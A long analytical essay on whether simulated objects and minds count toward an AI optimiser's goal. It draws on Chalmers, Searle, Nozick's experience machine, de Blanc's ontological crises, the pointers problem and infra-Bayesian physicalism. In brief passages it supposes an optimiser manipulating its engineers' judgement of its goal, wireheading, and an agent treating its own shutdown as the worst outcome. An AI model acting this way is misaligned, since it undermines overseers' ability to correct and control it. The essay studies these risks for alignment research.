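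The test also helps determine how detailed a simulation must be. A system has a causal topology at several levels of detail, and a simulation has to reproduce only the level on which the property depends. For the mental properties of a brain, Chalmers suggests that this is probably the level of neurons or something coarser. He adds that brains are noisy, so the tenth decimal place of any quantity is unlikely to matter. If a property is not an invariant, no amount of detail is enough, so simulating a paperclip atom by atom produces no more steel than keeping a tally of paperclips.

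### Six things to simulate

| Thing | What it depends on | Does simulating it produce one? |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip that holds physical paper | Size, stiffness and contact with the paper | No |
| Storm | Moving air and water | No |
| Chess game | Which moves follow which | Yes |
| Proof | Which statements follow from which | Yes |
| Bank balance | What the bank owes, and what other people accept | Only inside a simulated economy |
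| Mind | Disputed | Yes, if causal organisation is enough |

A paperclip enlarged to the size of a bus would no longer hold two sheets of paper together, even if its parts still pulled on one another in the same pattern. A goal that required only a paperclip's shape, and not the ability to hold paper, would also exclude simulated clips, because the memory cells that store the shape don't have that shape themselves. However, the file that stores the shape is a real paperclip design, so a machine whose goal was to have as many designs as possible could keep them all in memory.

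A simulated game of chess is a real game, because the rules don't depend on what the pieces are made of. But a computer can't by itself produce a game against a particular person, so someone who beats a program that imitates the world champion has not beaten the world champion.

A proof is the clearest case of a simulated thing being the thing itself, because people outside the computer can use it. Hofstadter's third student, Pat, insists that a simulation is only a simulation, but concedes that a computer's calculations are "not exactly fake" because the answers are right. A valid proof from a simulated university is valid everywhere, whereas simulated rain can't water a physical field. An optimiser can also save fewer resources by leaving detail out of a proof, because one false step makes the proof invalid, while a model of a paperclip with one atom in a thousand missing still looks like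 a paperclip.

Even when a thing consists of bits, a simulation of it may not be the thing itself. A bank balance, for example, is an entry in a bank's computer. A customer could copy the bank's whole system onto a laptop, with every record affecting the others as they do in the original, and raise her own balance to a million pounds. She couldn't spend the money, because the bank would owe her no more than before. Chalmers makes a similar exception for knowledge, which also depends partly on the environment. Someone who knows there is milk in the fridge would stop knowing it if a flatmate drank the milk, even if her brain didn't change. A simulation of the whole economy would contain balances that simulated shopkeepers accepted, but an optimiser that wanted actual pounds would have to earn or steal them.

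### Virtual realism and fictionalism

Chalmers later defended a view that might seem to rescue the simulated paperclip. Chalmers (2018), in *The Virtual and the Real*, argues that the objects in virtual reality are real digital objects. Rebuschi, in *Pour un pseudo-dualisme du virtuel*, lists the four claims that make up this virtual realism: virtual objects really exist, virtual events really take place, experiences in virtual reality are not illusions, and they are as valuable as other experiences. (Chalmers's own summary is a little more cautious about the last claim, and says only that virtual life can have roughly the same sort of value.)

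A digital object is a data structure that exists physically in a computer and has real effects. When a player opens a virtual door with a virtual key, one data structure changes another and also changes what the player sees.

McDonnell and Wildman (2020), in *Virtual Reality*, argue that virtual objects are fictional. They build on the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, which starts from games of make-believe. In one of his examples, children in a wood agree that every tree stump is a bear. The stumps are real and determine how many bears there are in the game, but the wood contains no bears. Walton calls objects that play the stumps' role props. *Valuable Fictions*, a talk at the Collège de France that develops this approach, describes digital objects as props too. The data structure behind a virtual key corresponds to the stump, and the key corresponds to the bear.

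Realists and fictionalists agree that the computer and its data structures exist. They disagree about whether "the virtual key" refers to a data structure or to something players imagine with its help. Chalmers answered McDonnell, Wildman and several other critics in *The Virtual as the Digital*, largely by clarifying what he means by digital objects and data structures.

Whether a virtual object exists is a separate question from whether it belongs to the same kind as its original. In *Virtual Reality*, Juul (2019) reports that Chalmers counts a virtual calculator as a real calculator because it has the right organisation and does calculate. Juul objects that games and virtual worlds always implement only selected features of their originals, and that this applies to even the most detailed virtual car. Nearly all the savings from simulating a paperclip come from leaving features out, so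 his objection is strongest against the simulations an optimiser would most want to use.

Virtual realism leaves α at zero for a machine that counts steel paperclips. If Chalmers is right, a virtual paperclip is a real data structure, which in a typical memory chip consists of electric charges in silicon. It isn't made of steel, so the machine wouldn't count it, just as it wouldn't count a real paperclip made of chocolate. A machine that counted paperclips of any material would still need some reason to classify a data structure as a paperclip, and a data structure that can't hold paper is a poor candidate.

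Champagne (2024), in *The Virtual isn't Real*, disputes Chalmers's further argument that objects in a perfect and permanent simulation could count as real, because our own world could just as well be virtual. Even if the whole universe does run on a computer, a steel clip would be part of the main computation, while a simulated clip would be part of a program on a computer inside it. The two would still differ, just as the live cells of a Game of Life grid differ from those of a second grid simulated within it. A machine with a goal about the steel around it would therefore keep making clips from wire.

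### Can a simulated mind be a mind?

Minds are the strongest case for simulation, because having a mind may well be a matter of organisation. Functionalists believe, roughly, that what a mental state is depends on what causes it and what it causes in turn. Chalmers accepts this account for what he calls psychological properties, such as learning and perception. If two systems have the same causal organisation, they share these properties almost by definition.

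How an experience feels is harder to settle, and Chalmers addresses it with a thought experiment called dancing qualia. Qualia are felt qualities, such as the redness of red. He supposes that a brain and a silicon copy have the same causal organisation but different experiences. A surgeon could turn the brain into the copy by replacing a few neurons at a time with chips that respond to every signal as the neurons did. Two stages along the way must then differ in less than a tenth of their parts and also differ in experience, so that one has a red experience where the other has a blue one.

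Now the surgeon fits the brain at the earlier stage with both versions of the circuit that differs, neural and silicon, and a switch between them. Flipping the switch changes the experience from red to blue and back. But the rest of the brain receives the same signals either way, so the person doesn't hesitate, remark on the change or remember anything odd. Chalmers finds it absurd that experience could change so much without the person being able to notice, so he concludes that the experiences can't have differed.

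The argument depends on that sense of absurdity. The set-up guarantees that the person's reports stay the same, so the lack of a reported change is not evidence that their feelings stayed the same. Someone who already thinks that feeling depends on living tissue can accept that the person wouldn't notice a change, even though this would be strange.

A chip inside a brain is also different from a program on an ordinary computer. Chalmers connects the two cases by imagining demons that do the neurons' work. Each demon first replaces one neuron, then neighbouring demons are merged until a single demon keeps track of the whole brain with marks on paper. Chalmers argues that there is no reason for experience to disappear at any step, because the marks, with the demon's help, still affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons did.

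Searle used a similar set-up to argue the opposite. In his Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese follows an English rule book for matching Chinese symbols. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle concluded that no program is enough for a mind, because a program specifies only how to manipulate symbols by their form, while thoughts have meaning.

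The usual reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the whole room understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle answered that the room, like the man, has no way to get from symbols to meanings. Chalmers sides with the reply and says Searle confuses a program with a running program. The text of a program is only a set of formal rules, but a computer running it is a physical system whose parts act on one another, as a brain's do. In Chalmers's own example, any experience belongs to the whole system and not to the demon.

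### The biological and integrated-information objections

Searle thought that a creature without a brain could have a mind. His example was Martians with heads full of green slime, who would have minds if the slime had causal powers equal to those of a brain. But he regarded consciousness as a biological process, like digestion, and thought that a program that models the brain doesn't think, just as a program that models the stomach doesn't digest anything.

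In *The Causal Topography of Cognition* (2012), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad makes the same point with a furnace, whose causal structure a computer can simulate without producing the furnace's heat. He thinks minds seem different only because nobody can see from outside whether a system feels anything. Chalmers replied that flying and digestion differ from minds because they depend on more than causal organisation. Harnad would have to show that feeling does too, and he hasn't identified the extra physical ingredient. But Chalmers's argument that there isn't one still depends on the dancing qualia thought experiment.

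The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues raise a narrower objection. They conclude from integrated information theory, which Tononi introduced in 2004, that an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness even if it simulated a human brain perfectly. The theory identifies consciousness with a physical system's integrated causal structure, which is roughly how far the system affects itself as a whole, beyond the effects of its separate parts. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures this integration. Φ depends on a machine's physical components, whatever the variables in its program represent. In an ordinary computer, each transistor directly affects only a few others, and the wiring is the same whether the program models a brain or the weather. A brain rebuilt from chips, with one chip for each neuron and the same connections, might have a high Φ.

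If they are right, experience would fade as Chalmers's demons merged, even though behaviour would stay the same. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing that looks intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious, and many critics treat this as a reason to reject the theory.

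### What this means for a goal about welfare

An optimiser that maximises welfare has to take a position on this dispute. If functionalism is true, a simulated person who enjoys an afternoon adds as much welfare as a physical person who enjoys it equally, so α is 1. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) assumes that suitably designed AI could be conscious, and argues that digital minds could get far more welfare than humans from the same resources. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind with enough hardware might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

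Designers could also leave out the boredom and tolerance that limit human pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, because a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring within moments, while one meal adds far less to that chance. Designers wouldn't need to copy this imbalance.

Digital minds could also achieve welfare efficiently under other theories of what welfare is. If welfare consists of satisfied preferences, a designer could create minds whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist. Shulman and Bostrom note that attributing preferences to a machine doesn't require controversial assumptions about consciousness, though some philosophers would refuse to count such an odd preference. If welfare consists of goods such as knowledge and friendship, digital minds might have more of these than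 humans can.

If Searle or Harnad is right, α is zero for simulated minds, and a galaxy of computers simulating happy people would contain no happiness. The optimiser could still build artificial minds from some other material with the right causal powers. If integrated information theory is right, the optimiser would need hardware wired like a brain, perhaps with a physical component for every neuron. It would then lose the saving from using one processor to update many neurons in turn.

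An optimiser that isn't sure which theory is true can use a probability for α. If a simulated life is worth as much as a biological one when functionalism is true and nothing when it is false, α equals p, the probability the optimiser gives functionalism. In the budget model, it should simulate whenever p is greater than cₛ/cₚ. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that sustains one human life for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 months of digital life for each month of human life, so the threshold is 1/120.

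An optimiser that was 98% sure that simulated minds feel nothing would therefore still choose them over people, and would probably produce no welfare at all. Anyone alarmed by this has a reason to want the optimiser to keep both people and simulated minds, or to doubt that maximising expected welfare is the right goal. The problem doesn't arise for steel paperclips, because no discovery about consciousness could show that a data structure is made of steel.

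### Nozick's experience machine

Even if simulated minds are conscious, people may want things outside their own experience. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they chose. Neuroscientists would stimulate a woman's brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she was floating in a tank. She wouldn't know that she was in the machine.

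Nozick thought people had good reasons to refuse to plug into an experience machine. They want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and somebody floating in a tank is hardly any kind of person. They may also want contact with something deeper than a world that other people have designed. If people have a reason to turn down better experiences, something besides experience matters to them.

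People who refuse on these grounds have world-state goals. The novelist knows she would be delighted with her book in the tank, but she refuses because she wants the book to exist, and it won't if she enters the tank. Hibbard's model-based agent gains nothing from a forged picture of a full warehouse for much the same reason. Nozick's example suggests that an agent able to simulate success need not settle for it, though it doesn't show that every intelligent agent would refuse.

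Nozick also imagined a result machine, which would bring about in the world any result its user could have produced. Some people would refuse this machine too, because they want to do the work themselves. A paperclip maximiser would turn down the experience machine, but it would use the result machine because it has no wish to do the work itself.

Hedonists, who believe that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly, have several replies. People may refuse because they worry that the machine will break down, or because others depend on them. They may also be biased towards the life they already have. In surveys, people asked to imagine that they are already inside the machine are less eager to choose reality. Hedonists can also argue that people's choices are poor evidence of what is good for them. Disliking deception is useful in ordinary life, but that habit might lead someone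 to refuse the machine and be worse off.

Someone who gives the reply about habit defends hedonism as a theory of welfare but concedes that people's preferences can be about the world. An optimiser that maximised welfare as hedonists define it might put everyone in experience machines, while one that satisfied people's preferences would have to leave out those who refused.

### Carlsmith on contact with reality

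The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the usual experience machine thought experiment leaves too much unspecified. The person in the machine might be alone or with other conscious people, and she might be right or wrong about the simulated world, the world outside, and whether she is in a machine at all. A simulated world with real friends and discoveries, whose inhabitants know where they are, is very different from solitary delusion. He does not think the issue is whether a world is made of bits or atoms.

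To isolate the value of contact with reality, he imagines a physicist inside a simulation who receives results from a particle collider that never ran, even in the simulation. The machine also stops her from noticing errors in her reasoning. She is thrilled with her theory, but it doesn't describe even the simulated world.

Carlsmith prefers a version of the experience machine thought experiment in which you learn that you have spent your whole life in the machine. Your friends and family are crude figures without minds, and things disappear when you look away from them. You can stay and forget what you have learned, or leave for a world with real people but a somewhat worse balance of pleasure and pain. You begin inside the machine, so a bias towards the status quo would favour staying. A hedonist who considers only her own good would stay, because only the balance of pleasure and pain matters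 to her. Carlsmith would usually leave if the difference in pleasure were moderate.

Carlsmith doesn't claim that everyone should share this preference. A friend of his would happily enter a machine if the world's problems were solved, and Carlsmith thinks that would be fine. He himself would hesitate to leave a machine if leaving meant something like permanent mild depression. He is also unsure what contact with reality involves beyond accurate beliefs, since even the milk in a fridge is fundamentally a quantum system that nobody perceives as it is. In the budget model, someone like Carlsmith has an α between zero and one that depends on what the simulation contains.

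Many ordinary interests depend on contact with reality. Carlsmith mentions a stamp collector who is horrified to learn that the stamps in the machine were fakes. A paperclip maximiser resembles this collector, except that it need not enjoy collecting.

Chalmers's test gives different results for different human wishes. A mathematician could prove a real theorem in a simulated world, and two people could become friends there if simulated minds are minds. But nobody there could learn the actual history of Rome from invented records or climb the physical Everest. An optimiser designed to save computation would have a particular reason to replace friends with figures that only smile and agree, because such a figure takes far less computing than a second mind. This would satisfy someone who wanted only the feeling of company, but a person who wanted a friend would not have one and might never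 find out.

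## Goals that do not say whether a simulation counts

So far α has had a definite value, even when nobody chose it. But people usually specify a goal with only the situations they expect in mind, and the goal can leave α undefined in others. Suppose engineers teach a factory machine what a paperclip is by showing it ten thousand objects, each labelled as a paperclip or not. The objects include staples, hairpins and clips that have snapped in two, but no simulations. The rule "bent wire that can hold paper" fits every label, and so does a broader rule that also accepts a detailed simulation of such a wire. The two rules differ only over simulations, so the labels don't determine whether a simulated paperclip counts.

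Human values present a similar difficulty. People care about much more than their actions can show, so an AI that learns their values from behaviour has to predict the rest from a limited sample. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*.

A finished program may still return a number for a simulated clip. A trained classifier might give it 0.3 because its shape is right but its weight is wrong, and that number would then act as α, although nobody intended it. A utility function can return no number if the model it was written for does not include simulations.

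### De Blanc's ontological crisis

An agent can end up in this position when it replaces its model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. If the agent adopts such a model, its utility function loses the inputs it was defined on, and the agent can't plan until it fixes this. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains.

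An observation-based goal avoids the problem, because the possible observations stay the same when the model changes. But it encourages wireheading, so de Blanc instead looked for a systematic way to translate the old utility function into the new model.

His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. Each action moves the world from one state to another with certain probabilities, and each state produces observations with certain probabilities. The translation, φ, gives every state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The utility of a new state s is then a weighted average of old utilities:

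U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) U_old(t),

where the sum runs over the old states t.

To find φ, de Blanc also used a second table that translates old states into new ones. His procedure translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts there what an action would do, and translates the result back. With a good pair of tables, the result is close to the new model's direct prediction. The same has to hold when starting from the old model, and the translated states should also predict the right observations. De Blanc measured each mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. A program then adjusted the tables step by step to make the total divergence as small as it could.

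He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand on the rightmost one. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle square almost evenly between the old second and third squares. The rightmost square therefore keeps its utility of 1 and the others get 0, as most people would expect.

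If the agent had instead wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the new middle square would have received a utility of about 0.5. A translation can produce fractional utilities even when the old utility function contained only zeros and ones.

De Blanc's method can be applied to a simulated paperclip, though he did not discuss simulations. Suppose the old model has two states, a shelf with a clip on it and an empty shelf, with utilities of 1 and 0. The new model adds a third, in which the shelf is empty and a computer is simulating a clip. The new state's utility, α, depends on which old state it resembles in what the agent can do and observe. If the agent works entirely through stock-control software that treats steel and simulated clips alike, α is 1. If the agent has a gripper and regularly fastens papers together, the new state behaves much more like an empty shelf, and α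 will probably be close to 0.

Mixed evidence leads to odder results. An agent might have a stock screen and a scale, and a simulated clip might always appear on the screen but never register on the scale. Under the old model, this combination can only be an error. If in that model the screen is wrong 1% of the time and the scale 5%, the combination has a probability of 0.99 × 0.05, or about 5%, when there is a clip, and 0.01 × 0.95, or about 1%, when there is none. Based on the observations alone, the best translation therefore treats the simulated clip as a clip. If the error rates were swapped, it would treat the simulated clip as an empty shelf. Whether the agent made physical clips or simulated ones could then depend on the quality of its scale, which has nothing to do with what the engineers wanted.

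De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors, and it takes too much computation for large models. He also suggested that, before switching the agent on, programmers could translate its utility function into every model it might adopt. Programmers who thought to check could then see what value simulated clips receive.

### The pointers problem

A better method of translation would still need a way to tell what the old model was referring to. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that human values depend on latent variables, which a model infers instead of observing directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. People want others to be happy, not just to look happy, so they care about the variable's true value. But the variable belongs to their model of the world, which may be wrong.

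Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, an AI that wants to help can't make them happy, and convincing the person that the ghosts are happy wouldn't achieve what the person values. The AI will make bad predictions if it adopts the person's model of the world, but a better model won't include what the person cares about. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, a latent variable in the person's model corresponds to in the world or in another model.

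It is easier to pin down what "tree" refers to than what "ghost" refers to, because trees form a pattern that recurs in many places. Examining one tree tells an observer something about the next, and even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice this. Steel paperclips form a pattern too, but if simulated clips might count, "paperclip" could refer to more than one pattern. A narrow pattern includes only wire objects, and an observer can use one specimen to predict the weight, springiness and rusting of the others. A wider pattern also includes detailed simulations, and an observer can still use one specimen to predict the shape of the others and perhaps their springiness. Both patterns are real, so studying paperclips more closely would not show which one the engineers' variable refers to.

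A review under Wentworth's post proposes defining the agent's utility in a fixed, deliberately incomplete model. Every more detailed hypothesis about the world must then include a rule for translating its states into that model's terms. This prevents an ontological crisis, because the agent never considers a hypothesis in which its utility is undefined. However, two hypotheses could predict the same observations and differ only in whether their rules count simulated clips as paperclips. The review leaves open what an agent can be expected to learn when no observation distinguishes its hypotheses.

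A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), questions whether a good translation between two models always exists. If none does, an AI should fail gracefully instead of using the best one available. De Blanc's procedure, however, always produces some translation. In the example with the scale, neither old state fits the observations well, so a cautious machine could take the poor fit as a reason to stop and ask.

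The people an optimiser asks may not know whether a simulation counts. In the follow-up's version of the ghost example, almost everyone in a society tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and they justify honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives this way. If they learned that there were no ghosts, they might keep those values, drop them, or keep only the ones they would have come to hold anyway. They would want to think carefully before deciding, rather than trust their first reaction. Engineers could probably decide in an afternoon whether simulated paperclips count, but people who value friendship might need much longer to decide about a simulated friend.

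Asking the engineers also gives the machine a motive to steer their answer, like the one Everitt and Hutter's chess agent had. The machine would try to persuade them that simulated clips are as good as steel ones.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Simulations always count in infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of agents that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel designed to solve a different problem. An agent such as AIXI has hypotheses about its own observations, so it needs both the laws of physics and complicated rules for turning them into the pixels of its camera, for example. Kosoy described one drawback to Filan in the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. If somebody throws a towel over the camera, the agent may seriously consider that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black. That is a very small addition to a hypothesis about pixels, though it would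 be an extremely contrived one in a theory about particles.

A physicalist agent describes the world from the outside and then looks for itself in the description. It holds a joint belief about the physical universe and what every program would output. To judge whether the universe runs a particular program, the agent asks whether the physical universe would look different if the program had a different output. If so, the universe runs the program. If not, the agent can't be sure that it does. For example, if nobody had ever worked out 7 × 9, typed it into a calculator or arranged objects in seven rows of nine, nothing physical would depend on the answer.

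The agent finds itself by applying this test to its own source code. It then chooses actions to minimise a loss (the negative of utility) that depends only on which programs the universe runs and what they output. A selfish agent might want the universe to run the agent's code with the inputs it would get from a nice bath and tasty food. For a paperclip maximiser, the designers choose a model of physics in which they can define paperclips, and the agent wants the universe to run simulations of that physics that contain many paperclips.

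So running the right program is itself the outcome the agent wants. Kosoy told Filan that accepting this view means "there is no difference between a thing and a simulation of the thing". In the budget model, α is 1.

The theory assumes this value of α rather than deriving it from anything about paperclips. An agent of this kind can't prefer steel to a simulation of steel, because its loss depends only on computations. Chalmers's argument about causal organisation gives some support to that assumption for minds, but not for objects that have to hold physical paper. Kosoy considered letting the loss depend directly on physical states, but the agent would then need rules for finding large objects such as paperclips among the particles, and the theory was meant to avoid such rules.

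The designers still decide how detailed a simulation must be when they choose a model of physics. Writing 10⁵⁵ into a counter would not be enough, because that number doesn't depend on how any simulated physics turns out.

Repeating a simulation doesn't help either, because the number of copies has no meaning in the theory. Kosoy argues that there is no clear way to count them. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies of a program, but it is hard to say how many copies one computer runs if it calculates every byte twice to catch errors, or if it has thicker wires. A billion identical runs of one simulated paperclip are therefore worth no more than a single run. To gain more, the optimiser would have to simulate a world with many paperclips or make the runs differ.

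### The monotonicity principle

The original theory also restricts the goals an agent can have. Under the monotonicity principle, an additional running program can never make an agent worse off. This is because the agent can be certain that a program is running, but never that one isn't, since a finer description of the universe might always reveal more programs, perhaps in some structure below the level of quantum fields. The agent considers a range of probability distributions instead of a single one, and judges each plan by the worst of them. If it disliked a program, the worst case would be that the program was already running somewhere, and nothing the agent did would make a difference.

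A rule that an agent can't want any computation not to run is no obstacle for a paperclip maximiser, which never wants fewer paperclips. But it rules out much of ordinary morality. The agent can want the universe to run a happy person's life, but it can't also want it not to run a miserable one's. It must rank the destruction of everything as the worst possible outcome, although people can easily imagine worse. A selfish agent must treat its own death the same way, which would be dangerous in a machine that somebody may need to switch off.

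One critic imagines an agent that can get a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing him for a hundred years. The agent assumes the worst about whatever it hasn't observed, so it acts as if countless copies of this torture already exist inside quarks and one more adds almost nothing. It doesn't assume hidden ice creams exist, because those would be good, so it makes the trade. The example works only if each extra copy matters less than the last, as in Kosoy's theory.

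Kosoy called the principle the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework. She and Appel suggested several responses, including that humans are not perfect physicalists, that something is wrong with the mathematics, and that people should accept the consequences. She also pointed out that the principle depends on allowing that anything might be running somewhere.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the principle by changing how the agent works out which programs are running. Roughly, the new method keeps only possibilities in which no more programs run than the agent's beliefs require. An agent can then conclude that a program is not running, and can prefer that it not run.

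A drawback of the change is that an agent can gain new possibilities about which programs are running when it narrows down its beliefs about physics and computation. This never happened in the original theory. It can happen in the revised one because an agent with no information at all is confident that computations and physics are unconnected, and has to abandon this belief when it learns something.

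The theory also lacks proofs that a physicalist agent can learn to act well, which the post describes as its biggest gap. The post speculates that AI systems may eventually behave like physicalist agents. If they did, they might value simulated paperclips whatever their designers intended. The post's main evidence is that one framework addresses several problems in the theory of agents at once. That is a reason to study the framework, but it is weak evidence about what a trained system will value.

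### Acting on a small probability

An agent could also assign probabilities to the possible readings of its goal, as the welfare maximiser did with theories of consciousness. If it gives probability p to the reading on which simulated clips count in full, and 1 − p to the reading on which only steel clips count, then p again replaces α in the budget model.

Suppose the agent again has 20 megajoules, enough for 1,000 steel clips, and a clip must exist for a year to count. A ten-megabyte geometric model on a spinning hard drive takes about 79 joules for the year, nearly all of it for storage, so the agent could have about 253,500 simulated clips instead. If p is 1%, the simulated clips are worth 2,535 steel ones in expectation, so the agent makes no steel clips, even though it is 99% sure that the simulated ones are worthless. If each clip had to last three years, the same energy would be enough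 for only 84,500 simulated clips, worth 845 steel ones in expectation, so the agent would choose steel.

With the one-year requirement, the agent would do even better if it found out which reading is right before using its energy. It would then have a 1% chance of 253,500 valuable clips and a 99% chance of 1,000, for an average of 3,525. It should be willing to use up to 28% of its energy to get a reliable answer. But it can't get that answer by measuring paperclips, so it has to rely on what people tell it, which again gives it an incentive to influence them.

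### What the calculation assumes

A fixed utility function does not depend on p. A machine that counts only steel clips can be unsure how many there are in a warehouse, but not whether its goal is about steel. Even if it concludes that its designers would probably have accepted simulated clips, it won't act differently. For p to matter, the designers have to build an agent that is uncertain about its own goal, for example by giving it several candidate utility functions, as Dewey proposed.

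A fixed function that scores a simulated clip at 0.01 leads to the same choice between steel and simulation as a p of 1%, but an agent with that function has no reason to ask whether simulated clips count, because it already knows what one is worth to it. An ontological crisis leaves an agent without a utility for some states, but doesn't automatically create the uncertainty that would give it a reason to ask. The designers must still decide whether the agent should fill the gap with a translation, a set of probabilities or a request for help.

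The calculation also needs a common scale for the two readings. It assumes that a steel clip is worth one unit on both, but multiplying a utility function by a positive number does not change the preferences it represents, so the two functions alone do not determine how their units compare. An agent with a single fixed function never has to make this comparison.

Another rule gives the best achievable result a score of 1 on each reading. Making 1,000 steel clips then scores 1 if only steel counts, and 1,000/253,500, or about 0.004, if simulated clips count too. Filling the hard drive with simulated clips scores 0 on the first reading and 1 on the second. With p, the probability that simulated clips count, still at 1%, steel has an expected score of about 0.99 and simulation 0.01, so the agent makes steel clips. It would simulate only if p were above about 0.501, and even a huge fall in the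 cost of computing would barely change that threshold.

Steel clips count on both readings, so the original calculation can reasonably use them as the common unit for paperclips. But this choice gives enormous influence to any reading on which clips take almost no resources. Suppose the agent also considers a reading on which each addition to a tally counts as a paperclip. At a nanojoule per update, 20 megajoules is enough for 2 × 10¹⁶ updates. If the agent gives this reading one chance in a trillion, the tally is worth 20,000 steel clips in expectation, about eight times as much as the geometric models. The agent would then use all its energy on counting, although it is almost certain that a tally contains no paperclips.

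## Experiments with people and with AI systems

Nozick assumed that most people would refuse to enter the experience machine, but he did not survey anyone. Philosophers have since asked several groups of people, and the answers depend heavily on how the question describes the choice. These answers are some of the best evidence about whether an intelligent agent will accept something it knows to be a simulation. Researchers can do more with AI systems, because they can choose what a system is rewarded for and observe what it learns.

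### People who learn that they are already inside

People may refuse Nozick's machine just because they dislike change, since reality is also the life they already have. Adam Kolber suggested in 1994 that philosophers should also ask people to imagine that they are already connected and can leave. Felipe De Brigard (2010) tried this with 72 American undergraduates. In the scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door and explains that your whole life has been a computer program. According to the wording quoted in the blog post *a response to experience machine* (2022), the machine was meant for somebody else, and you can either go back to your real life or stay connected and forget the conversation.

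De Brigard gave each of three versions of the story to 24 students. Among students told nothing about life outside, 54% chose to leave. Among those told they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, 13% (three students) chose to leave. Among those told they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% did.

The Monaco answers are the surprising ones, because a student who cared only about pleasure and contact with reality should probably have left. Monaco seems to offer plenty of both. De Brigard attributes the answers to status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for keeping things as they are. This bias favours staying in reality in Nozick's question and staying in the machine in De Brigard's. In *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), he also mentions risk aversion, since people know the life they have and can only guess what the other would be like. Neither explanation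 implies that those who stayed were satisfied by simulation as such.

The percentages are imprecise because the groups are small. If 13 of 24 students choose to leave, the true figure among similar students could plausibly be from 35% to 72%. In another version, De Brigard added that life outside was nothing like the life the students knew, and 59% chose to stay. Basil Smith (2011) put a similar question to a more varied sample from two countries, and 71% stayed. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, suggests that Smith's figure is higher partly because his wording put more emphasis on having to start life again.

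Smith objected that relationships figure differently in De Brigard's question than in Nozick's. In De Brigard's, anyone who leaves the machine loses every friend they have known. Staying for those friends isn't necessarily a bias, although it means preferring simulated friends to real strangers.

### Choosing for Boris

Dan Weijers tried to write a fairer version of Nozick's question. In August 2012 he gave seven versions to students in four first-year classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing, and each student answered one. Of the 79 students who read Nozick's version, 66 (84%) chose reality.

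Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reprints the version that Weijers considered least biased. A stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and he won't remember choosing. The students had to ignore the effects on other people and say what was best for Boris. About 55% chose the machine. (Rowland gives the sample as 82, but no whole number of students out of 82 makes the 54.5% he reports. A note in Weijers's article implies 77, of whom 42 would make exactly that percentage.)

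Weijers used two intermediate versions to find the source of the difference. According to his conference slides, *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), removing irrelevant features from Nozick's wording raised acceptance of the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and dividing the stranger's past between reality and the machine added another 12. The last step doesn't isolate status quo bias perfectly, because the new wording also gives the reader evidence that the stranger has been happier in the machine. In an earlier run in 2011, that step also added 12 points, with 75 of 124 students choosing the machine when the stranger's past was divided and 45 of 93 when it wasn't.

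A rough calculation combines Weijers's result for Nozick's question with De Brigard's result for the reversed question. Suppose some people always choose reality, some always choose the machine, and the rest keep whatever they have. The 84% who refused to enter the machine would include those who always choose reality and those who keep what they have, while the 54% who chose to leave it would include only those who always choose reality. Then 54% would always choose reality, 30% would keep what they have and 16% would always choose the machine. Using De Brigard's version in which 59% stayed, the figures become 41%, 43% and 16%. These numbers are only illustrative, because the students came from different samples and read different descriptions. But they suggest that status quo bias explains a good part of the refusals and leaves many unexplained.

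### Distrust of the machine

People may also refuse Nozick's machine because they don't believe the description. Weijers asked students to explain their choices, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 34% of those who refused showed imaginative resistance. This means they rejected something they had been told to assume, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Weijers judged that another 10% had imagined things the question didn't contain, and he included people who found the machine scary or unnatural. The article objects to this because Nozick himself thought the machine's artificiality was a good reason to refuse.

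These answers reflect what people believe about the machine rather than what they want. A paperclip maximiser might likewise avoid simulated clips because it expected the computer to fail, even if it valued them as much as physical ones.

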